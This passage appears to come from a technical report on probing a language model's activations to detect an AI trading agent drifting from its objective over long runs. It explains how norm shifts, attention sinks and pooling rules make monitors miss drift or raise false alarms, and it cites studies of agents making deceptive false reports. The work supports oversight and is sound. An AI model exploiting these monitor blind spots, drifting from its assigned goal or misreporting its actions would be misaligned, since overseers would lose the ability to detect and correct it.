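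However, attention sinks can exist without spikes in the first token's norm, so a small norm doesn't show that a model has no sink. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm's rescaling. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600. In the retrained version, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500 at every layer. Yet the share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

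The spike also depends on how a model was trained. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) report in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the largest entries grow during training until they are stopped by weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so four times the decay would halve the spike. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed shared none of their three largest entries. Measurements from one model may therefore be of little use for another, even one with the same architecture.

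### Norms after the first token

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on later positions, with norms measured in seven models on ten kinds of text. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the average norm of generated tokens was nearly constant from one position to the next. The table gives the standard deviation of individual norms, as a percentage of the mean, at a layer three quarters of the way through each network.

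| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

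A single token can account for most of the large variation in activation norm across all prompt tokens. In a prompt of 100 tokens, where the first has norm 14 and the others have norm 1, the standard deviation of the norms is 114% of their mean.

The last column limits how much norms can have grown. If norms rise steadily from 1 to r over a text, the variation is 58% × (r − 1)/(r + 1). The variation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 12.5%, so even if steady growth caused all of it, norms would have risen by only about half (r = 1.55) over the generated text. The base version was far less stable. Gemma's norms varied widely even at the last prompt token, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to extra normalization in its design.

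The generated texts were probably short, since the study's steering tests sampled 128 tokens at a time. A brief search of preprints found no measurements of residual-stream norms over thousands of tokens, and an agent's run can have a hundred thousand. The evidence therefore gives no reason to expect the norms to grow much over a long run, but it doesn't rule that out.

In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) found that a single entry of the first-layer attention output in Llama-3.2-1B varied less across texts as the texts got longer. They used 100 texts of each length. With random tokens and no position information, the entry's standard deviation was roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens, as it would be for an average of N independent values. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would reduce the standard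 deviation tenfold. The decline was still clear with ordinary sentences.

This matters for goal probes if the objective reaches late tokens mainly through attention to the system prompt. As the same total attention weight spreads over more tokens, the objective's share could fall, and the difference between the two classes along w could shrink with it. A head that attends mostly to the sentence stating the objective would avoid this problem. The attention output is also only one of many additions to the residual stream, so a smaller spread in that output need not mean a smaller residual stream norm.

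There is even less evidence on the mean. Li and colleagues found that the average attention output drifted with length, but their model had only one layer and no residual stream. In larger models, Ruscio and colleagues measured a related effect, how much a token's absolute position helps predict attention scores once the distance between tokens is known. In Llama-3.2-3B, position explained an extra 29.6% of the variance for the first five tokens, 3.2% for tokens 12 to 24, and 0.3% after token 200. Part of the reason is that attention weights are divided by a sum over all tokens so far, and a new term can change that sum a lot after five tokens but hardly at all after 5,000.

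If that pattern holds at greater lengths, position itself should shift the mean very little after the first few hundred tokens. The content of the context can still shift it. In the consciousness conversation described earlier, the factuality scores of all the answers moved in the same direction within a few turns. For an agent at token 50,000, a context full of stock prices is probably more likely to shift the mean than the position itself.

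### What each change does to a score

Suppose that at the start of a run, the average projection w·x is 6 when the agent pursues profit and 2 when it pursues low emissions. Placing the threshold halfway between these averages gives b = −4, so the average scores w·x + b are 2 and −2. The probe raises an alarm when the score is above zero. The table shows what happens when activations late in the run change but the agent's objective does not.

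| Change | Projections | Scores | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 2 | 2 and −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Norm halves | 3 and 1 | −1 and −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Norm doubles | 12 and 4 | 8 and 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Norm triples | 18 and 6 | 14 and 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean shifts by w·m = 2.5 | 8.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 |

Scaling multiplies the projections but leaves b at −4. The profit run still scores higher than the emissions run at every stage, so the AUROC within any one stage is 1. But once the norm has tripled, an agent that faithfully pursues low emissions scores 2, the same as an agent pursuing profit at the start. Pooling the first and fourth rows gives four pairs of a profit case and an emissions case. Three are in the right order and one is tied, so the AUROC drops to 0.875.

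The problem arises because both projections were positive before scaling. If they had been 2 and −2 with b = 0, scaling could not have changed the sign of a score. A builder can check for this problem in the training data by comparing the midpoint of the two projections with the gap between them.

For most of the models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, changes in scale alone would rarely cause errors of this size. In the example, the norm has to double before the average emissions case reaches zero, and fall by a third before the average profit case does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the standard deviation is 12.5%, those changes are 8 and 2.7 standard deviations. In Gemma, a fall of a third is only 1.6 standard deviations, so the same probe would be less reliable on that model.

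Shifting the mean by a vector m adds w·m to every score, so the direction of m matters more than its size. If w = (0.5, −1, 2), then m = (1, 1, 1.5) raises every score by 2.5, as in the last row of the table. But m = (4, 2, 0), which is about twice as long, leaves the scores unchanged because 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.

In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, a shift m in a random direction would typically move the score by only ‖w‖·‖m‖/64. With ‖w‖ = 1, a shift of length 20 adds or subtracts about 0.3. But real shifts are unlikely to be random. For example, a probe for profit probably overlaps somewhat with financial vocabulary, which builds up in a trading agent's context with every step.

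Attention sinks cause a third kind of error when a probe averages over tokens. Suppose the first token has a projection of 140 on every prompt. It adds 140/50 = 2.8 to the mean over a 50-token prompt, but only 140/10,000 = 0.014 to the mean over 10,000 tokens. If the other tokens have projections of 6 or 2, as before, the 50-token means are 8.68 and 4.76, and training sets b to −6.72. On 10,000 tokens the means are 6.01 and 2.01, so the scores are −0.71 and −4.71. Both scores are negative, so the probe misses the agent that pursues profit, even though the other tokens' projections are the same as in training.

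Late runs with known objectives can help tell these errors apart. Scaling changes the midpoint and the gap in the same proportion, while a shifted mean changes only the midpoint. If only the gap shrinks, the objective has become harder to read, and if the gap turns negative, the direction has reversed. The midpoint and gap would also both double if the mean shifted by 4 while the objective's signal doubled, so it helps to record the norms too.

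### Dropping sink tokens

The simplest fix is to leave out the first token. In the example above, this restores b = −4 and makes the average the same at both lengths. It also loses nothing, since the first token's activation contains no information about the rest of the text. Probes that read only the last token don't have this problem.

Finding all the sinks is difficult. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the starting marker from the first position to the ninth in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, a strong sink appeared at the ninth, so a rule that always drops the first position can miss it. McClendon and colleagues saw the sink's position vary between training runs and located it by looking for the largest entries. Baroni and colleagues excluded the first token and every end-of-text marker when they computed a typical norm. An agent's context could contain many such markers, because each message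 and tool result may begin or end with one.

A probe builder could instead drop every token whose norm is more than, say, five times the median. That would remove a first token with 14 times the norm of the others, but would miss the first tokens in OLMo-2 and most Qwen3.5 models. These smaller spikes distort the average less, but in a 50-token prompt, even a first token with five times the norm of the others can contribute up to a tenth of the average.

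Models without a fixed starting marker need more care. In Qwen2.5-3B, the first word of the text becomes the sink, and Ruscio and colleagues found that its identity explained 91% of the variation in the main component of one attention head's output. But Shi and colleagues found that the first token's activation in Qwen3-4B pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs. The two models may differ, or the small differences that remain in the first token's activation may be enough to affect a head's output. In either case, leaving the first token out of the average does not remove its effect on later tokens, so it is safer to begin the training prompts with the same text as the agent's context.

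Dropping sinks also does nothing about changes in the other 99,999 tokens.

### Normalizing each activation

Dividing each activation by its norm before training and applying the probe removes differences in scale. An activation's size then has no effect on its score. The model's layers do much the same before they use an activation, so their computation depends far more on its direction than on its size, as McClendon and colleagues note.

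Normalizing activations seems to remove little information. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on raw activations, on normalized ones, and on the norm alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on a truthfulness dataset was 81.6% with raw activations, 81.1% with normalized ones and 53.8% with the norm alone. On a sentiment dataset, the figures were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. The pattern was the same in Gemma, despite its unstable norms. None of these probes had to transfer to longer texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether normalization helps on long runs.

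Normalizing before averaging also limits the influence of sinks, because no token can then count for more than any other. Gahtan and colleagues averaged activations over each passage, measured how much the averages differed from layer to layer, and compared the result with a theoretical reference value. Normalizing the activations first changed the result from 24% below the reference to 41% below it for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 17% above to 34% below for Gemma 3 12B. The result stayed at 41% below for OLMo-2-7B, whose first token's activation is at most 1.5 times as long as the others.

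Normalization can't correct a shift in the mean, and it can weaken a probe's signal even when the activation's component along the probe direction w hasn't changed. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along w and 4 orthogonal to it. Its norm is 5, so the normalized component along w is 0.6. If the context later in the run raises the orthogonal part to 12 and the component along w stays at 3, the norm becomes 12.4 and the normalized component falls to 0.24. A raw probe would give the same score both times, but the normalized probe would lose more than half of its signal.

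The right probe depends on what the builder wants to know. The next layer also receives a normalized activation, so the objective may really have less influence on what the model does next. But if the builder only wants to detect whether the objective is still present, the raw projection is the better measure.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in their one-layer model, which they trained to find the largest item in lists of up to 16 and then tested on longer ones. Normalizing the attention output raised accuracy on lists of 4,096 items from 44.2% to 49.2%. It kept the overall spread across entries more stable, but the spread of any single entry still shrank as the lists grew. Similarly, normalizing an activation fixes its length, but its component along w can keep shrinking.

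### Standardizing by position

The most thorough repair corrects the mean and the scale together. The builder collects activations from a set of reference runs, computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of every entry at position t, and gives the probe

z_t = (x_t − μ_t)/σ_t

This removes any shift or rescaling that affects all runs equally at that position, even if it varies nonlinearly over the run. A single adjustment to the threshold could correct only a constant shift.

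The method needs long reference runs and assumes that position t holds the same kind of content in all of them. Token 40,000 may fall in a table of prices in one run and in the agent's reasoning in another, so the mean activation there blends the two and fits neither. Separate averages for tool results, reasoning and actions would help but would require more data.

A more serious risk is that subtracting the mean also removes the goal signal, as step-index residualization can. Suppose the builder has ten reference runs in which the agent was told to pursue low emissions. At step 1, all ten have a projection of 2, so the mean is 2 and every corrected projection is 0. By step 60, eight agents have drifted to profit and have a projection of 6, while the other two remain at 2. The mean is now 5.2, so the corrected projections are 0.8 for the agents that drifted and −3.2 for the two that did not.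 Drifting therefore raises an agent's raw projection by 4 but its corrected projection by only 0.8. If all ten had drifted, their corrected projections would have stayed at 0.

The corrected scores still rank the runs correctly at step 60, so an evaluation that compares runs at the same step would not reveal the failure. It would affect an alarm that follows one agent over time.

A variant needs no reference runs because it takes the mean and standard deviation from the run itself. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for each entry of the activation, over all the tokens in one response, to remove baseline levels that differ between samples. This suits a signal that rises and falls within a response. But it can hide a constant goal from a probe, because an agent that pursues profit from the first token to the last and one that pursues low emissions throughout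 would both have an average corrected score of exactly zero. A live monitor also could not use this version, because the mean and standard deviation depend on tokens the agent has not yet produced.

A safer method is to compute the mean at each step from reference runs in which the builder knows the objective at every step, giving both objectives equal weight. In the example, the mean at step 1 is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. If the context has raised all projections by 2.5 at step 60, the mean there is (8.5 + 4.5)/2 = 6.5. Subtracting each step's mean removes this shift, so the two objectives are at 2 and −2 at both steps.

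The trading simulation already has suitable runs, because its baseline agents work towards a known goal without pressure. But their context contains no messages from angry stakeholders or news of rivals succeeding with the opposite policy. If those messages shift the mean along w, a correction based on the baseline runs will not remove that shift, and the probe could falsely indicate drift.

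## How token scores are combined over a long context

A pooling rule combines a probe's token scores into one number for a prompt, step or run. This rule can make the probe fail even when the probe's direction still works and every token score is correct.

Averaging token scores over a long context can hide a small amount of evidence, an effect called signal dilution. Suppose a token scores +5 if it carries evidence of whatever the probe detects and −1 if it doesn't, and an average above zero raises an alarm. In a 200-token prompt with 100 evidence tokens, the average is (500 − 100)/200 = +2, which raises the alarm. In a 900,000-token context with the same 100 evidence tokens, the average is (500 − 899,900)/900,000, or about −1, which doesn't. With k evidence tokens out of n, the average is −1 + 6k/n, so evidence has to make up more than a sixth of the text to raise an alarm. A hundred evidence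 tokens are enough only if the text is shorter than 600 tokens.

The rule in this example is mean pooling:

S = (1/n) Σ s_j, where s_j = w·x_j + b

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. The mean changes with length because a spike at the first token counts for less in a longer text, as the previous section showed.

Length can affect the mean even without irrelevant text. If two prompts differ only in their last token, all earlier activations are identical, so the averages differ only by the difference between the last activations divided by the number of tokens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 statements. Removing the division by length cut the share of statements that a difference-of-means probe classified as true from 66% to 55%. These prompts had a median length of 20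 tokens or less.

### How the maximum grows

Taking the highest token score, S = max s_j, avoids dilution. In the example, the maximum is 5 at either length. But a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance.

If the scores of n harmless tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that all of them stay below a level t is Φ(t)ⁿ, where Φ(t) is the chance for a single token. The table shows the consequences for the mean and maximum of the scores.

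| Tokens | Standard deviation of the mean | Average maximum | Chance that the maximum exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 3.9 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 4.4 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 4.9 | over 99.9% |

The maximum score among n harmless tokens grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n), so going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises it by only 1.6 standard deviations. That increase is still enough to hide real evidence, because a token that scores 4 standard deviations above the mean stands out among 1,000 harmless tokens but falls below the typical maximum among a million.

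Real token scores depart from this model in two ways. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so a million tokens provide fewer than a million independent scores, and the maximum grows more slowly. Scores may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would make the maximum grow faster.

### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Most other rules average over a few tokens and then take the highest average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used an exponential moving average because their mean-pooled probe did badly when dangerous content was a small part of a long prompt. They trained the probe with mean pooling as before. When applying it, they started from E₀ = 0, updated the average at each token, and took the highest value:

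E_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1), S = max E_j

Cunningham and colleagues used an exponential moving average with α = 0.5, which gives the latest token a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. This reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 58% of its original value, about as much as averaging three tokens. They turned each score into a probability before averaging, whereas later work averages the raw scores. On prompts about biological weapons, the mean-pooled probe did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The moving-average probe's performance was between those of classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much.

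McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling means to activation probing. It averages every run of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

S = max over t of (1/w) Σ s_j, for j from t − w + 1 to t

They used a window of w = 40 tokens. Even a window of 10 reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 0.32, so the typical peak over a million tokens is about 1.5 instead of 4.9. But the evidence then has to be concentrated. In the example, a window's average exceeds zero only if at least two of its ten tokens are evidence.

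Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, first pass each activation x_j through a small neural network to get y_j. A learned vector q sets the token's weight and another, v, sets its value:

S = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

The probe has several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up their results. The neural network and the weights make the probe nonlinear.

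Attention pooling can still dilute the evidence in a long context. Suppose q·y_j is higher by 5 for evidence tokens, which gives each of them e⁵ = 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The evidence then has 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt, but 1.6% among 900,000 tokens. To keep half the weight in the longer context, each evidence token would need about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, and fitting short prompts does not require a ratio that large. Late evidence also has less effect on the score in a live run. Kramár and colleagues show that the pooled score can be updated one token at a time, by moving it towards the new value in proportion to the new token's share of all the weight so far. For a token of ordinary weight, that share shrinks as the total grows.

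To avoid dilution, Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax, which takes each head's highest value and adds these up over H heads:

S = Σ over h of max over j of (v_h·y_j)

*Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as a baseline, explains that each MultiMax head is a single learned vector, much simpler than an attention head in a transformer. Accidental peaks add up across heads, so if each head's peak rises by 1.6 standard deviations between a thousand and a million tokens, the sum over ten heads rises by 16.

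The next table applies the single-score rules to the opening example. The evidence tokens are consecutive, except in the last column, where one stray token that scores +8 replaces them.

| Rule | 100 evidence tokens in 200 | 100 evidence tokens in 900,000 | One stray token in 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
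| Attention, evidence and stray tokens weighted 148 to 1 | 5.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.1 |

Only the rolling mean gets all three cases right with a threshold of zero, but it would fail if the real evidence were a single token.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried having the language model combine information from across the prompt. They appended a question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then probed the last token. This worked about as well as the moving average, but the model had to process the extra text. They assumed this would cost 3% as much as running the model, compared with 0.1% for the moving average. An agent monitor could copy the context after each step and add a question about the current objective. The probe's score might then reflect how the model answers questions about its goal, which can differ from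 what it does.

### Short training prompts and million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues ran the most direct test of how pooling affects transfer from short to long inputs. Their probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, mostly short attack requests (up to 10,000 tokens) and ordinary traffic, plus some multi-turn conversations.

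For the long tests, the researchers surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers did not use any long inputs to train the main probes or set their thresholds.

They set each threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data:

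weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. The validation data contained only short attacks and short ordinary traffic, so in practice one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. The threshold then stayed the same for every test. Each type of probe was trained from 100 random starting points, and the version with the lowest validation error was kept.

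The table gives the results on long inputs, along with the weighted error over all the tests, which included short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average and maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
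| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe combines two of the rules above. It computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average, so a token containing evidence shares the attention weight with at most nine others.

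The mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every long attack but only 13.69% of short ones. Replacing the mean with a moving average and a maximum reduced misses on long attacks to 1.73% without retraining the direction, so the token scores still contained evidence of the attacks. This supports the view that directions learned from short prompts can transfer to long contexts, at least for this label. But the change also caused many more false alarms. The probe flagged 13.55% of long harmless inputs and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

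The choice of threshold could explain part of this. Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5, which favours stricter thresholds. With that weight, the moving-average linear probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 4.19% of long harmless inputs, a much better balance than with a weight of 5. It still flagged 67.21% of the harmless cybersecurity conversations.

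The linear baselines may also have been weaker than they needed to be. On a separate set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained with the same software had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to training settings tuned for larger probes. The best probes in the main test are all nonlinear, but some of their advantage may come from better training. The main comparison also had no linear probe with a ten-token rolling mean, so it can't separate the effect of the longer window from the effect of the nonlinear parts.

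The attention probe misses 88% of long attacks, but its overall error is only 3.53% because long attacks are one of five kinds of attack in the average and false alarms are weighted ten times as heavily as misses. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but in these results it raised no false alarms and instead missed attacks, as expected from dilution.

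MultiMax has the opposite problem. A version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of long harmless inputs. A likely reason is that accidental peaks add up across heads, while the threshold is still the one set on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they kept also relied on maxima. The final one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless inputs.

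Small differences between the better probes mean little. Every probe except the one trained on long inputs has a miss rate on long attacks that is a multiple of 1/231, which suggests that the test set contained 231 such attacks. The selected probe would then have missed seven and the moving-average probe four. The selected probe's advantage over the linear baselines in overall error is much better supported, since it held in every resampling of the random starting points.

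### The cost of training on long inputs

Training the attention probe on long inputs, with the same pooling rule, cut its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%. Its false alarm rate on long inputs rose from 0.0% to 1.17%. The earlier failure therefore came from the weights the probe learned on short prompts, since the same probe can learn weights that work on long inputs.

The improvement required 22 times the training resources. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes, so a thousand such inputs need 8 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues could not fit the full set in their accelerators' memory and had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe came close to the same accuracy using only short training prompts, so a better pooling rule is the more efficient fix for this task.

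Runs of the trading simulation last 64 steps and are about a tenth as long as these inputs, so storage would probably be less of an obstacle than labelling.

### Smoothing during training

A linear probe can also be trained with smoothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 that uses activations from all layers to detect harmful content as the model writes. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single stray score can't flag an entire exchange. In deployment, a moving average replaces this window because it requires storing only one number.

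The training labels cover whole exchanges, although the harmful part may come late. Two exchanges can share the same harmless opening and have opposite labels, and ordinary training would then push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. To prevent this, the method weights the training error at each token t by

exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_t′/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. If three smoothed scores in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 4, and τ is 1, the third has 99.8% of the weight. The low scores at the start then cost almost nothing. In a harmless exchange, the same peak of 4 would also get nearly all the weight, and training would push it down.

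Using smoothing and weighting together let through fewer attacks than using either alone, and using neither let through the most. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This analysis used only the first 20,000 tokens, so it covers only the early part of many agent runs.

The same weighting could help train goal probes. A builder could label a run "drifted" without finding the exact step and let training concentrate on the highest smoothed scores. But those scores might come from the angry emails that preceded the drift rather than the drift itself.

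### Which rule suits a goal

The Gemini study classifies harmful user inputs, and a prompt counts as harmful if any part of it is, so taking the maximum token score fits that task. The maximum may not suit an agent's objective, which is a property of the model that should persist from step to step.

Evidence from other labels suggests that the best rule depends on how the signal is spread over the text. When McKenzie and colleagues probed for high-stakes situations, attention, a softmax-weighted average and the mean worked best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The two rules based on maxima came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been decisive. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) looked for false claims in answers of about 740 tokens. For both models tested, methods that combined many positions beat those that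 read one fixed position. The maximum was clearly better than the mean for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the two tied for the 70-billion-parameter one.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the maximum over tokens worked best for detecting social and governance topics, and the last token worked best for environmental ones. It took the maximum of each activation entry before applying any probe, which can give a different result from taking the highest probe score. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe's weights are w = (1, −1), their scores are 3 and −3, so the highest score is 3. The entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which scores 0.

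Averaging is far more sensitive than taking the maximum when a signal is present in every token. Suppose a change of objective raises every token's score by 0.2 standard deviations. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the mean also rises by 0.2, which is more than six times its own standard deviation of 0.032. The maximum rises from about 3.2 to 3.4, well within its normal variation.

An average over the whole run reacts too slowly. If a trading agent's tokens score −2 while it pursues low emissions and +2 after it drifts to profit at step 50, the average stays below zero until step 100. A maximum over the whole run reacts at once but can never come down. If the agent's instructions include a switch from profit to cutting emissions, the maximum would stay high after the agent had correctly switched. News articles that praise profit could also raise the maximum before the agent had done anything.

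Averaging within each step avoids both problems, because it uses many tokens and starts again at the next step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) supports this choice for detecting agents' errors. Its results were significantly worse when it used a step's last token instead of the average over the step's tokens. The paper attributes this to evidence in the middle of the step, such as the reasoning or the arguments of a tool call.

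The average should probably cover only the tokens that the agent writes. A step in the trading simulation is about 1,400 tokens long, and much of it is news and tool results. If the agent writes 200 of these tokens and 100 of those carry evidence of its goal, the scores from the opening example average −0.6 over the whole step and +2 over the agent's own text. The choice of tokens matters more if the model retrieves its objective only when choosing an action, rather than keeping it in every activation.

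A monitor then has to combine the step averages. One option from industrial quality control is the cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses and never falls below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the average at step t, in standard deviations from its normal level, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. Suppose drift raises z_t by 1 from step 41 of a 60-step run, and k is 0.5. Before the drift, C_t keeps falling back towards zero. Once the drift starts, C_t gains about 0.5 a step and reaches roughly 10 by the end. The drift would raise the highest single-step average only from about 2.3 to 2.9. But a lasting shift in the mean activation would raise C_t in the same way, so this rule depends on the corrections in the previous section.

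A maximum is still useful when an agent acts on a different objective only briefly. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on false reports by agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. They replayed the runs through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash, scored only the agent's own text, and took the highest token score as the run's score. Their linear probe for explicit false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and each additional turn in a run is another chance for a false alarm.

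Among the pooling results, Zhang and colleagues' is the closest match to long agent runs, but they trained on agent runs as well as synthetic dialogues, so it doesn't test transfer from short prompts. The activations also came from a second model, which would miss an objective the agent never expressed. Taking the maximum token score also suits false claims, which are usually confined to a sentence or two, better than it suits a lasting change of goal.

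A builder who saves the probe's score for each token can later compare all the rules that use only these scores without rerunning the model. The test runs should include lasting drift from the goal, a brief departure from it and a permitted change of goal, because a rule chosen on only one of these could fail on the others.

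## Whether an alarm threshold survives the move to long runs

A probe can rank long runs well and still make a poor alarm. An alarm uses one threshold, while AUROC averages over every threshold, including some that would flag half of all harmless runs. Suppose every drifting run scores 5, 90% of harmless runs score below 5, and the other 10% score above 5. A random drifting run then outranks a random harmless one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless runs has to be above 5, so it misses every drifting run.

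Operators need low false-positive rates because drift is rare. If one run in 1,000 drifts, an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate raises about 50 false alarms for every drifting run. Long runs make a low rate harder to keep because the probe has more chances to raise a false alarm, and its scores may differ from those the builder used to set the threshold.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor checks a run n times and each check has probability p of raising a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false-positive rate for the whole run is

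R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Checks per run | 5% per check | 0.5% per check | 0.05% per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 95.4% | 26.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39.4% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over a run of 100 independent checks, the false-positive rate per check must be about 0.05% (1 − 0.95^(1/100)), or one in 2,000. The AgentDecept probe for false reports caught every deceptive run only at a false-positive rate of 5% per turn. At that rate, it would flag about 95% of harmless runs of 60 independent turns.

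Checks within a run are not independent, because consecutive steps share most of their context. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence:

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

If each of n checks has a false-positive rate of p, the rate for the whole run ranges from p, when all the checks raise false alarms on the same runs, to np, when no run has more than one false alarm. With p at 5%, the rate per run could be anywhere from 5% to 50% over ten checks, and from 5% to 100% over a hundred, so the rate per check is a poor guide to the rate per run. Because the rate per run can't exceed np, a false-positive rate of 0.05% per check keeps the rate over 100 checks at or below 5%, however the checks depend on one another.

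Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) measured this effect in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, using a linear probe that fires on tokens where a model may be reciting its training data. They set the threshold so that about 10% of tokens in their calibration text exceeded it. On ordinary text, the probe fired at least once in 78.4% of 40-token continuations by Pythia-2.8B. The rate would have been 98.5% if each token had an independent 10% chance of firing, so dependence between tokens lowered it, but not nearly enough. A similar probe on Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote up to 160 tokens, fired in every ordinary answer.

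Requiring several consecutive high scores reduces false alarms. When three consecutive tokens had to exceed the threshold, the probe fired in 31.5% of the ordinary Pythia continuations and 48.8% of the ordinary Qwen answers. The requirement also lowered detection of the memorized sequences the probe was meant to catch, from 96.9% to 85.2% for Pythia and from 100% to 58.0% for Qwen. A lasting change of goal should meet this requirement more easily than a short burst of recitation.

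### Setting the threshold on whole runs

A builder can avoid having to model the dependence between steps by calibrating on whole runs:

1. Collect long runs in which the agent kept to its assigned goal. Each should come from a different task, because ten attempts at one task are too alike to count as ten independent runs.
2. Score every step exactly as the live monitor would, with the same layer, pooling rule and corrections.
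3. Keep only the highest score from each run. A safe run raises a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so this number already reflects the run's length and the dependence between its steps.
4. Sort the m highest scores in descending order, put the threshold at the r-th, and raise an alarm only for scores strictly above it.

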